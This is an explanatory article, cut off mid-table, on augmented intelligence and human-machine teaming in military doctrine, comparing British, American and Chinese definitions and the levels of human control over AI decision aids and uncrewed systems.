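# Augmented intelligence and human-machine teaming in military doctrine

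## What is augmented intelligence?

Augmented intelligence is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to improve a person's understanding and decisions, with the person still deciding. Many armed forces say that AI should strengthen human judgment in this way. Their documents usually discuss it alongside human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems or robots do interdependent parts of one task. Two American computing researchers worked out the essentials of both ideas between 1960 and 1962, one of them in a report for the Air Force. The US Department of Defense put human-machine teaming at the centre of a strategy in 2014 and 2015.

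An analyst might watch video from a drone above a road while a tool draws a box around anything in each frame that it classes as a vehicle, and attaches a label and a score. In an automated version of this task, the software acts on every box above a set score. It adds the vehicle's position to a list of possible targets or sends another drone to follow it, and the analyst learns of this afterwards, if at all. In an augmented version, the boxes appear on the analyst's screen, and she uses them to choose which ten minutes of an eight-hour recording to study closely. She rejects a flagged lorry because it is market day and the lorry came from a clinic, adds a vehicle under a camouflage net that the software missed, and passes on her own judgment.

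The example resembles a real programme, Project Maven. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) describe how the Pentagon and later the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have used it to detect, tag and trace objects or people in collected imagery, so that analysts can decide where to look first.

The software may be identical in the two versions, so the difference is easy to lose. If the tool produces 400 boxes an hour and the analyst must accept or reject each one, she has nine seconds per box. If she accepts nearly all of them, the task is automated in practice, even if her job description says otherwise. One cause is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it.

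### Licklider and Engelbart

In 1957, J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, recorded what he did during the hours he counted as thinking. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that he spent about 85 per cent of that time getting into a position to think, by finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting six experiments on speech into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that a sample of one, himself, was inadequate, but concluded that machines could do most of this preparatory work better than people.

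Licklider proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and that they handle situations too rare for the program to have a routine for them. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, and do the clerical work between decisions. He wanted the exchange to be quick enough for thinking in real time. If a commander had to formulate a problem one day, see a programmer the next and wait until the following week for a twenty-foot sheet of numbers, for example, the battle would be over before the results arrived.

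Licklider distinguished this partnership from automation that had fallen short. He observed that in some large control systems of his day, the operators mainly did the tasks engineers had found infeasible to automate. That left the operators helping the machine, as the analyst with nine seconds per box does.

Licklider also expected the partnership to end. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. The period in which people and computers did best together, he wrote, might last ten years or 500. His case for the partnership rests on what machines cannot yet do, and they can already do more than when he wrote. He gave computers a "clearly secondary status" in pattern-matching, which is all the vehicle detector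 does. Military documents that treat human judgment as permanently necessary therefore need another justification, such as responsibility for the use of force.

The word "augmenting" comes from Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), his report for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, defined it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, gain the understanding they need, and derive solutions. Engelbart gave the example of an architect who designs a building at a screen three feet wide, assisted by a computer he called a "clerk". The computer redraws the building from any angle and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

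Engelbart treated a person as one part of a system that also contains artifacts (tools), language (the concepts and symbols the person thinks in), methodology (the person's procedures) and training. He called this system H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. A change in one part affects the others. For example, a machine that let writers copy and rearrange old drafts would change how they composed as well as how fast. Engelbart came to accept the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his aim, on the understanding that it meant amplifying the intelligence of the whole system without changing the person's native intelligence.

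For the drone analyst, the detector is an artifact, the categories "vehicle" and "launcher" are part of the language, and the order of her checks on a sighting is part of the methodology. If a force buys a better detector but leaves her procedures and training the same, it has changed only one part of the system.

### Chess and the Third Offset Strategy

The idea entered American defence planning largely through chess. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ (Friedel, 2026, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*). Kasparov responded by trying chess with a computer's help. In a 1998 match in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov each had a PC running chess software beside the board. Kasparov (2010) writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew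 3–3 because the machines cancelled his advantage in calculation.

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people with machines dominated the strongest computers playing alone, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines to examine positions deeply. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

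Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, used the story in 2015 to argue for the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon had launched the year before. An offset strategy is meant to cancel an opponent's strengths with new technology and new forms of organisation instead of matching them. Work (2015), *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural National Security Forum*, describes two earlier cases. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to counter larger Soviet forces, and from the 1970s it relied on precision-guided munitions. By 2015 Russia and China were approaching parity in guided munitions. AI came from commercial firms and would be available to everyone, so Work looked for the American advantage in the people who would use it.

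He listed five components:

- learning systems that sift large volumes of data, including satellite imagery, and cue human analysts;
- human-machine collaboration, in which machines help people make better decisions;
- assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics and warning devices for soldiers;
- human-machine combat teaming, in which people and uncrewed systems operate together;
- semi-autonomous weapons linked by a network and hardened against electronic and cyber attack.

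The second component is augmented intelligence under another name. Work's example was the F-35 pilot's helmet, which combines data from all around the aircraft into one display. The fourth includes crewed-uncrewed teaming (called manned-unmanned teaming in older documents), in which crewed vehicles or aircraft operate together with uncrewed ones, as the Army's Apache helicopter does with the Gray Eagle drone.

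Work said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but he accepted that machines could make decisions where people react too slowly. He said Israel's Iron Dome air defence system calculates which incoming missiles will land on empty ground and decides by itself not to fire at them. He expected machines to act on their own in cyber defence too. He called the five components a hypothesis, and expected spending of $12 billion to $15 billion on war games, experiments and demonstrations to test it.

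Breaking Defense (2015) reported that what Work called human-machine teaming was known in chess as a "centaur", after the creature that is half human and half horse. Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, used "centaur warfighting" as a synonym. In the opposite arrangement, the "minotaur", a machine directs people. Adam Elkus, in War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine, and War*, traced the strategy back to Licklider and cautioned against automating everything, because replacing people to make work easier often creates unintended problems.

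Chess is nonetheless a poor model for war. Kasparov calls it a "100 percent information game", in which both players see everything all the time. The drone analyst has to guess what is under a net that the enemy put there to mislead her. An enemy can also cut off a machine's information, which a chess opponent cannot do. In the speech that included the chess story, Work described Russian forces in Ukraine jamming GPS signals until Ukrainian drones fell out of the sky.

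Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed result, so a player can find out which moves were mistakes, while the analyst may never learn what the lorry was carrying. Databases hold millions of past chess games. Unlike chess, military operations can harm civilians, and someone must answer for the losses.

In *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War*, Lohn (2020) gives the best reason for using the comparison anyway, which is that AI has been a serious factor in few competitions and the chess data are striking. This justifies studying chess but gives little reason to expect a battlefield to resemble it. The 2005 result also depends on the computers of that time. Kasparov writes that matches between champions and machines were by then no longer interesting because the machines had become too strong. Further progress could erode a mixed team's advantage in the same way.

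The finding about process might carry over from chess to defence, but defence accounts tended to omit it. Jason Matheny, then director of the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, said that a mediocre player with a mediocre chess computer could beat any grandmaster and any top machine, according to Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015). Kasparov's account does not support that claim. The amateurs won because they had a better method, the part of the system that Engelbart called methodology, and an armed force does not acquire a method by buying software.

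### The basic terms

Doctrine is officially approved guidance on how a force fights. Work's example was AirLand Battle, which changed the focus of the whole US Army late in the Cold War. Policy sets rules, and a concept explores a method that the force may adopt later. In the analyst's case, a rule that a person must confirm every vehicle before it goes on a target list is policy. A manual on how her unit passes confirmed sightings to the artillery is doctrine, and a paper on how one analyst might handle fifty drones in ten years is a concept. The sentence "AI will support human judgment" is therefore binding in a policy but a proposal in a concept.

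Her tool is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information or recommends actions to a person but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Engineers would create one if they put the same detector into a munition that chose and struck a vehicle on its own. Decision-support systems can still be closely involved in the use of force, since they can serve every stage of the targeting cycle, from finding a possible target to assessing the effect of an attack.

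Three phrases describe a person's role in such a sequence. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person acts, so it sends a sighting only after the analyst presses "confirm". With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervising person stops it, so it might send the sighting after thirty seconds unless the analyst cancels it. With a human out of the loop, the system sends the sighting without giving anyone the chance to intervene.

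These phrases describe where a person has control over a system, but not whether that person knows enough to use it well. Advocates of meaningful human control try to address this with a contested standard that requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power to govern a use of force. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* cites work, done for a NATO group, that divides the standard into five conditions: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. At nine seconds per box, the analyst is in the loop but probably doesn't meet the conditions for time and understanding.

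Four further terms concern what people can know about a system and who is responsible for its use.

| Term | Meaning | For the drone analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Information is available about what a system is doing, how it was built and where its limits lie | She knows that the developers used mostly daylight images of desert roads |
| Explainability | The system or its makers can give a person an understandable and accurate reason for a particular output | She can find out why the tool flagged this lorry |
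| Traceability | Records let others reconstruct how a system was built and how an output was produced | Investigators can later find the frame, the score, the software version and her response |
| Accountability | An identifiable person or body must answer for a decision and bear its consequences | A named officer answers for the strike |

A force can have some of these without the others. For example, complete logs may show which score the tool gave the lorry but not why. Transparency contributes most to calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in a given situation warrants. An analyst who knows about the desert images can rely on the tool more at noon in dry country than at dusk in snow.

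### How the software produces an output

Explainability is the hardest of the four to supply because of how the software works. An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. It passes these numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored values called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. The last layer gives one raw score for each category. A common formula then turns the scores into shares that add up to one by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If "truck" scores 2, "car" 1 and "background" 0, the results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the share for "truck" is 7.39 out of 11.11, or about 67 per cent. A video detector does much the same for many regions of each frame and also estimates where to draw a box around each object.

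During training, a program compares the classifier's answers with labels that people have given to thousands or millions of images, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, the finished classifier contains no rule such as "a launcher has a canister and four axles". Its percentage is also not a considered degree of belief, because the formula above makes the shares add up to one even when the object, such as a combine harvester, belongs to none of the categories.

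A large language model splits text into short pieces, computes a probability for every piece that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its weights come from training on enormous amounts of text, usually followed by further training that rewards preferred answers. This method produces fluent prose on almost any subject, including false statements. Nurkin and Siegel thought in 2023 that this tendency made heavy reliance on such models premature. They still favoured experiments, and pointed to war games in which the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting used the models to help human planners refine courses of action. The models have improved a great deal since then, but they still generate answers piece by piece.

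An officer who reports a launcher might explain that it had four axles and a canister, and that it left a depot her unit had been watching. Her colleagues can check each claim against the video. She may be wrong about her own reasoning, as people often are, but they can question her further, and she can be punished for lying. A classifier outputs only a score. Engineers can add a map of the pixels that most affected the score, but this shows where the evidence is, not why it indicates a launcher.

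A language model can write an explanation that mentions axles, canisters and depots and sounds just like the officer's. It generates that explanation piece by piece, as it did its first answer, and the explanation may read equally well whether or not those features affected the answer. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps can influence the answer, but they are not guaranteed to be a complete or accurate account of how the model reached it.

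## How do the United States, Britain and their allies define human-machine teaming?

The United States, Britain and their allies have no common definition of human-machine teaming. Britain's Ministry of Defence counts almost any useful combination of people, AI and robots as a human-machine team. The US Army prefers the term "human-machine integration", meaning units that contain both soldiers and robots. British and American researchers working together reserved the word "teaming" for tasks in the physical world. Hardly any official text uses the phrase "augmented intelligence".

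The definitions differ on whether a human-machine team can include software that has no body and doesn't move or fire anything, such as a planning assistant. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river. A staff officer gives a language model the reports on the bridges, the enemy and the brigade's fuel, and asks for three plans. The model drafts them and marks one bridge as too weak for tanks. She rejects two plans, changes the third and asks how the enemy might respond. Her commander then makes the decision. Whatever an armed force writes about human-machine teams applies to this assistant only if the force's definition includes it.

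### Britain's concept note

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), also known as Joint Concept Note 1/18, places human-machine teams at the core of future military advantage. It describes them as the "effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics into warfighting systems", using the capabilities of both people and technology to outperform opponents. The note's glossary has no entry for the term, so this description has to serve as the definition. It states a purpose but sets few conditions. For example, it does not require the person and the machine to depend on each other.

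The ministry's scope is equally wide, ranging from an aircraft carrier refitted with AI and robotics to a disposable drone that weighs under 200 grams. The ministry acknowledges that people usually picture physical robots, but it expects AI in command and in cyber operations to become more common and more important. It imagines a headquarters that is largely a virtual service. Software agents would filter and combine incoming reports, prompt commanders to look at emerging problems, and help with planning by modelling threats and anticipating an opponent's responses. The river-crossing assistant does this kind of work, so it falls within the ministry's scope.

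The people and machines in a team can also change. The ministry wants uncrewed systems to form a pool shared by many operators, so that whoever understands the situation best can take control of the most suitable machine and release it afterwards. A watchkeeper in an operations room should not be able to fly a complex aircraft at the push of a button, but with permission he could briefly take over its camera and point it at something the pilot needs to see.

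The ministry also says that people assess risk in context, and that risk "will remain a human responsibility". Otherwise, operators can adjust how much a machine does by itself. They might leave it to do low-risk tasks alone, with alerts that call them back in time to act. The ministry warns against AI that filters information until only one choice looks rational, which would create "the illusion of a human made decision". The planning assistant could do this by offering the commander one sensible plan and two hopeless ones.

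The note is a concept whose stated purpose is to guide the development of future forces and help frame policy. It does not tell British forces how to fight, although the UK Ministry of Defence lists it online under "guidance". In it, the ministry looks ahead to 2035 and assumes narrow AI, meaning systems optimised for specific tasks. The ministry wrote that the note's assumptions and deductions will no longer be valid if machines arrive that can do everything a human brain can do equally well.

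Current language models fall between those categories. The same model can, without modification, draft the plan for the river crossing, translate a captured letter or write computer code, but it cannot do everything a person can. Anyone who relies on the note in 2026 therefore has to judge which of its assumptions still hold.

### The British Army's three kinds of team

The British Army set out how it would apply the idea in its *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2022), subtitled "Generating Human-Machine Teams". It is a self-described draft, and its glossary is provisional until official defence terminology replaces it. The entry for "human-machine team" repeats the ministry's summary of the 2018 note almost word for word, so it describes what the note covers without defining a team. The Army relied on the British note for this entry, although it took the one for "interoperability"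 from NATO's terminology database.

The body of the document is more useful. The Army includes "mission support" systems, such as decision-support tools, as well as systems that directly affect the battlefield. It then describes three kinds of team, which it expects to follow one another as technology and trust grow:

- In an enhanced team, people add machines to an existing force and use them as tools to do a human task better. They control the machines closely, which takes a lot of effort.
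- In an integrated team, the Army designs machines into the structure of the force. People and machines perform different tasks that combine into one result, and people assign tasks to the machines instead of steering them.
- In a supervised team, the machines outperform people and need only supervision.

If the brigade gives the river-crossing assistant to its existing planning staff, the staff and the assistant become an enhanced team. They become an integrated team if the Army instead halves that staff and redesigns the headquarters around the assistant, even if the software is identical. Only the second arrangement clearly makes the officers and the assistant interdependent, because the remaining officers could no longer do all the work alone.

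The Army planned to have an enhanced light brigade by 2025, integrated brigades by 2030, and these systems at every level of a division by 2035.

The Army writes that supervision will be enough to retain meaningful human control in supervised teams. However, a supervisor who is worse than the machine at a task may struggle to tell when it has made a mistake, and so may lack the understanding that advocates of meaningful human control ask for. The Army adds that military commanders will remain "wholly accountable" and that systems will always keep a "safety catch", but accountability and the ability to stop a machine do not give the supervisor that understanding.

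### Human-machine integration in the US Army

General James Rainey, who led US Army Futures Command, described the main American purpose of human-machine teaming. "We should never again trade blood for first contact," he told soldiers in 2023, according to Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023). He wanted robots to find ambushes and minefields, and soldiers to be free for what he said only they can do, which is to make ethical decisions in combat. He said the Army would never give those decisions to a robot.

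Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who directed the office responsible for the equipment, distinguished integration from what the Army already had. He said soldiers had teamed with drones and uncrewed ground vehicles, had used bomb-disposal robots for decades, and had decision aids that used AI. Integration would focus on formations, he said, because soldiers fight as formations and not as individuals or individual systems. He envisaged ground and air machines working with one another and with crewed systems, with humans in the decision cycle.

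His colleague Lieutenant General Ross Coffman was less sure which of two relationships it would be, and said it might be both. Sometimes he thought a robot's purpose was to get the human into position to do what only a human can do. At other times he thought of robots as working dogs, which a handler moves into position to do what only the dog can do.

In the US Army's *Infantry* magazine, Young and Winstead (*Human-Machine Integration*, 2025) write that integration provides formations that "blend Soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles". They also report that, according to the Army's senior leaders, machines will not replace humans, but the right combination of the two can optimise a formation.

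Their example is an experimental platoon that an infantry company began to form in September 2023. It had 18 infantry soldiers, with four in the headquarters, five in an air section and nine in a ground section. One team in the air section flew a reconnaissance drone to find the enemy, and another used an armed drone or launched munitions that circle before they strike. The ground section sent wheeled robots with machine guns and four-legged robots with cameras ahead of the troops. Soldiers became proficient with all the equipment in about a week.

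In exercises, the air section often destroyed whole platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired a shot. The ground robots did less well. Their range was limited, and Young and Winstead write that much work remains on making them rugged, powering them and controlling them at a distance. Soldiers in the leading rifle platoon also often opened fire before the robots could absorb the first contact as planned. Putting people and robots in the same formation therefore does not ensure that they work as a team.

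British, German and Dutch units took part in one of the company's experiments in 2024. The American platoon there is hard to classify under the British Army's scheme. It was designed around its machines, which makes it an integrated team, but its soldiers steered many of the robots by remote control, which the British Army associates with enhanced teams.

The river-crossing assistant does not fit the American idea of integration, because it is not a vehicle and Rasch counted decision aids among the things the Army already had. He expected generative AI to speed up decisions when the Army added it to those aids. The headquarters of an integrated formation could therefore use the assistant, but the assistant would not be one of the machines that make the formation integrated.

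The U.S. Army's public descriptions are looser. *Fort Moore hosts Human Machine Integration Summit* describes integration as "optimizing how the Army is incorporating new technologies into formations", which is broad enough that it could cover a new radio. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) refers to integrated formations that take on risks soldiers would normally bear. As of March 2025, the Army planned to field the first such platoons by 2027 (The Washington Times, 2025).

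Storey (2025), an Army major who had worked on how the Army integrates new capabilities, called the definition of integration "nebulous". He proposed defining it as the process of joining humans and machines "into one cohesive system or unit". His article carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Army's official views.

Storey divided the process into four stages. In reinforcement, a machine does something better than a person can, as a cannon throws a charge farther than an arm could. Substitution takes the soldier out of danger, for example by sending a robot to deal with unexploded ordnance. In augmentation, which he likened to teaming, a person directs a drone without steering it continuously, or the drone follows its own priorities in support of a person. The last stage, replacement, is hypothetical. Machines would receive an objective and pursue it within the laws of armed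 conflict, with humans completely out of danger.

His definition is broad enough to include a cannon, but it leaves out the planning assistant. He adopts a dictionary definition of a machine as an apparatus that uses mechanical power, and the assistant uses none.

None of these American accounts is doctrine, but the Army's main operations manual, Field Manual 3-0, took up the idea of first contact in March 2025. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* reports that the manual now directs commanders to "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible". Commanders don't need a theory of teams to follow that instruction, and they could satisfy it with a small patrol of soldiers as well as with a robot. Richard Creed, who directs the office that writes the Army's combined arms doctrine, said units have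 to learn to use the new systems before the Army can decide what its doctrine should say.

The U.S. Air Force published *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 8 April 2025, soon afterwards. As its title indicates, the note is about the technology, unlike Britain's concept note, which was about the human-machine team.

### Collaboration and teaming

Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) define the terms more exactly in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, after workshops with experts in London and Washington. They use "human-machine collaboration" for cognitive tasks, especially making decisions, and "human-machine teaming" for a wider range of complex tasks in physical spaces. Robert Work had separated collaboration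 from combat teaming in a similar way in 2015.

They define teaming as a complex military process with a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both the human and the machine. In their example, operators send a drone into contested airspace under specific rules of engagement. The operators limit what the drone does, but it classifies targets without their direct intervention, and its classifications change what they decide next.

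They give artillery as an example of something that does not qualify. A gunner can predict what a gun will do, barring accidents and miscalculations, and the gun does not independently produce information or behaviour that the gunner must take into account. Storey's definition does include artillery, since he used a cannon to illustrate the first stage of integration.

By Kaushal and colleagues' definitions, the river-crossing assistant is a collaborator, because it helps officers think and does nothing in the physical world. But it also meets their test for a feedback loop, since the officer's rejection of two plans changes its next draft and its warning about the bridge changes her plan. Only the kind of task, then, can separate teaming from collaboration. Kaushal and colleagues accept that the most advanced applications will contain elements of both. If the officer let the assistant send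 a drone to inspect the bridge, it would start to move from collaboration into teaming.

The distinction is still useful in practice. An operator can see when a robot is stuck in a ditch, but a plan based on a misread fuel report may look sound until the vehicles run out of fuel. Armed forces need different tests and training for these two kinds of failure, and using separate terms helps them remember that.

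Kaushal and colleagues define both collaboration and teaming by interdependence. This excludes full autonomy, in which people only design and start a system. A team may still have autonomous parts, and removing one link between a person and a machine changes how their tasks are divided, but they still need to work as a team.

Nurkin and Siegel, writing for the Atlantic Council, argued that the Pentagon should widen its definitions of "teaming" to include AI agents with no physical form, such as decision-support software. Software of this kind accounts for the overwhelming majority of interactions with AI agents, although people usually imagine teaming as a person with one or more robots. Nurkin and Siegel also thought a wider definition would help the Pentagon see more uses for the technology, from combining data to reducing the cost of office work.

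The second argument is weaker than the first. A definition can help win support for a programme without describing it well, and software is not a teammate just because an organisation would benefit from buying it. The first argument is strong for training and safety, because a force that prepares people to work with robots but not with the software they use every day has neglected the more common case.

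Nurkin and Siegel divide a team into humans, machines, the interactions between them, and the interfaces through which they interact. To count as part of a team, the machine must have "a degree of agency" to make determinations in support of a mission, though how much is enough remains a matter of judgment. The planning assistant, which chooses what to put in each plan, would probably qualify, but a calculator that adds up the brigade's fuel would not.

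### The definitions compared

| Source | Must the machine be a robot? | Must the parties be interdependent? | Who decides? | Is the planning assistant in the team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2018 | No | Not stated | People remain responsible for risk; operators vary how much machines do alone | Yes |
| British Army, 2022 | No | Only clearly in integrated teams | People control, then assign tasks, then supervise | Yes, usually in an enhanced team |
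| US Army integration, as Young and Winstead describe it | Yes, a robotic or autonomous vehicle | Not stated; the two share a formation | Soldiers control the robots and commanders direct their use | No |
| Storey, 2025 | It must use mechanical power | They must form one cohesive system or unit | A person, until the replacement stage | No |
| Kaushal and colleagues, 2024 | For teaming, the task must be physical | Yes | Shared; full autonomy does not count | No, it is a collaborator |
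| Nurkin and Siegel, 2023 | No | They must interact | Humans stay at the centre, but the machine can make determinations | Yes, if it has some agency |

The right-hand column matters when an armed force assigns duties based on the term. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that operators train collectively with their AI systems, against thinking opponents, to learn where the systems fail. In Britain this advice covers the officer using the river-crossing assistant. If the US Army made the same recommendation for its integrated formations, it would cover the soldiers who drive the robots but might not cover that officer.

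### Augmentation as a stage

Official texts seldom use the phrase "augmented intelligence", and neither British glossary has an entry for it. The nearest official use is in the name of the US intelligence community's 2019 initiative, Augmenting Intelligence using Machines. Because "intelligence" is also the word for the information that agencies collect and analyse, the name can refer to improving what the agencies produce as well as how their analysts think.

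The idea of augmenting human intelligence is more common than the phrase "augmented intelligence". The UK Ministry of Defence wants AI to free people's mental capacity for ambiguous problems, and the British Army wants decision-support tools to help commanders make nuanced judgments about risk. Both aims resemble Engelbart's. But when the ministry writes "augment", it usually means adding something to a force. In its note, the ministry uses "augmentees" to mean extra people brought in to run a headquarters, and expects automation to reduce the need for them.

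The ministry also uses "augment" as the name for the first of three overlapping phases, in which machines make modest additions to what a force already has. In the second phase, parallel, they operate alongside older equipment as equals. In the third, supersede, they make some of that equipment obsolete. The ministry cites naval aviation as a precedent. Aircraft first scouted for battleships and helped direct their guns, then operated in parallel with them, and by 1941 carrier aircraft dominated war at sea.

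This sequence is mainly about equipment, and the ministry expects humans to remain longest in roles that require judgment in cluttered and unfamiliar places. Other accounts apply similar sequences to people. The British Army writes that humans will remain central to every team "until AI enables broader comprehension by machines". Storey places augmentation just before replacement, and says that insisting on a human in the loop currently prevents augmentation from being fully exploited. Although Kaushal and colleagues exclude full autonomy from teaming, they think teaming can be a step towards greater autonomy.

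Treating the partnership between people and computers as temporary is not new, since Licklider also expected his to end. But it makes some official assurances conditional. A promise to keep people central until machines understand more is weaker than Rainey's promise never to let robots make the ethical decisions, and readers can easily confuse the two.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. He set up Project Agincourt to plan it. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports on a memo that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued on 30 November. They aim for the Pentagon to send President Trump its choice of commander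 by 7 January and for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

West and Strasiser wrote that the command's mission now had official approval. The mission is to lead the department "in autonomous warfare by integrating the Joint Force and industry", and to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange". The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention teaming. It uses "integrating" to refer to the armed forces and industry, whereas the Army had used the word for soldiers and machines.

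Hegseth's choice of name suggests the same view. He said that at Agincourt in 1415 an English army used a new technology, the longbow, to defeat a larger French force in armour. He compared the longbow to inexpensive, mass-produced drones that could defeat expensive older weapons. His comparison is about the damage a cheap and effective weapon can do to an enemy, whereas the 2015 chess story was about how people and machines could work together better.

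The command does not yet exist. According to the National Law Review, the president could create it under existing law, but the budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need legislation. In its annual defence bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar headquarters, the US Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, whose name also leaves out teaming. In the autumn it was still uncertain whether the final law would include that proposal.

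Autonomy has replaced teaming at the top level of the Pentagon's plan, but the Army still uses the older term in a narrow sense. On 1 October Adam Telle, the acting secretary of the Army, issued guidance on how his service would carry out the plan. He told the Army to speed up the fielding of six kinds of autonomous capability by the 2028 fiscal year, including autonomous fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems. The last item in the National Law Review's summary is "manned-unmanned teaming", which covers only teaming between crewed and uncrewed systems.

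This change of vocabulary does not necessarily mean that machines will make more of the decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence warned in an annex to its 2018 note that "autonomous" is an unusually ambiguous word. In technical conversation, people often apply it to anything that works for a long time with little oversight, which can include a landmine. Under the stricter definition in the ministry's own glossary, an autonomous system must understand higher-level intent and choose its own course of action, while a system that follows predefined rules is only automated.

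Britain would therefore classify a drone that flies a preset route as automated, yet the same drone could easily belong to an American command for autonomous warfare. The mission statement also does not specify who approves a strike, a subject for the 2026 joint targeting doctrine. The memo does show that the Pentagon expects to need people. One of the memo's first deadlines, 4 December, was for directing the services on new career fields in robotics.

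## How do China, Russia and India describe the pairing of soldiers and AI?

Writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) treat the pairing of soldiers and AI as part of the larger idea of "intelligentized" warfare. They usually leave the most important decisions to human commanders, although some would let machines approve attacks in fast fighting and a few expect machines to decide alone one day. India has focused on criteria for judging whether a military AI system is trustworthy. American officials often claim that rivals such as China and Russia intend to remove people from decisions. Chinese publications support only a narrower version of that claim, and Russian intentions are harder to judge.

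### Intelligentized warfare

Bresnick (2024) explains in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that Chinese military authors divide modernisation into three overlapping phases. The first is mechanization. In the second, informatization, a force uses information technology to improve command and aim its strikes. The third, intelligentization (*zhinenghua*, 智能化), adds AI and related technologies.

The Chinese government announced in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, quotes a typical definition of the term from three authors at the PLA's National Defense University: a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". This definition does not specify what the AI does or who controls it. Most Chinese writers do not define the term explicitly, according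 to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*.

Scholars disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is doctrine. Bresnick wrote in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on it and deliberately kept the definitions vague. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees a "decisive doctrinal turn" in *The Science of Military Strategy 2020*, a book from the National Defense University. The book has authority because the university trains the PLA's most senior commanders, but it is a work on strategy, not a manual for how units should fight.

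Most of the other evidence comes from articles. *PLA Daily* is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and it publishes nothing without authorisation. When an officer's proposal appears there, the PLA was willing to print it under his name but has not necessarily adopted it.

### The Chinese terms

*Renji* (人机) means "human-machine", and *xietong* (协同) means working in coordination. Kania (2021) translates *renji xietong* as "human-machine cooperation" in the title of one *PLA Daily* article, and Iida translates it as "human-machine synergy" in another title. Iida's Japanese original, *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), uses the same characters in a phrase translated into English as "human-machine collaborative decision making". Someone who reads only English could think these translations of one Chinese term refer to three different concepts.

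Iida found three Chinese expressions for decisions that people and AI make together. He translates two of them almost identically, as "joint decision making" and "joint decisions", and the third means "mixed decisions". He took the lack of a fixed term as a sign that PLA authors had not agreed on how to divide the work between people and AI.

"Human-machine integration" usually translates *renji ronghe* (人机融合), in which *ronghe* means "to fuse". Chinese authors apply the idea to both units and headquarters. Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao, whom Iida cites, use it to describe crewed and uncrewed forces that fight as one system, with the machine changing from servant to partner. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors describe a "command brain", in which the computer becomes an extension of the commander's mind instead of an external tool. The planning assistant from the river crossing would fit Xu's command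 brain but not the US Army's idea of integration.

### What commanders and machines decide

Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science made one of the clearest proposals in *PLA Daily* in 2019. Iida summarises how they divide authority by the level of the decision:

| Level | What AI should do | What people should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical, such as air, missile and network defence | Hold command authority, because people react too slowly | Direct command in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives or in complex surroundings |
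| Campaign | Take over part of the planning, the choice of targets and the allocation of resources | The rest of those decisions |
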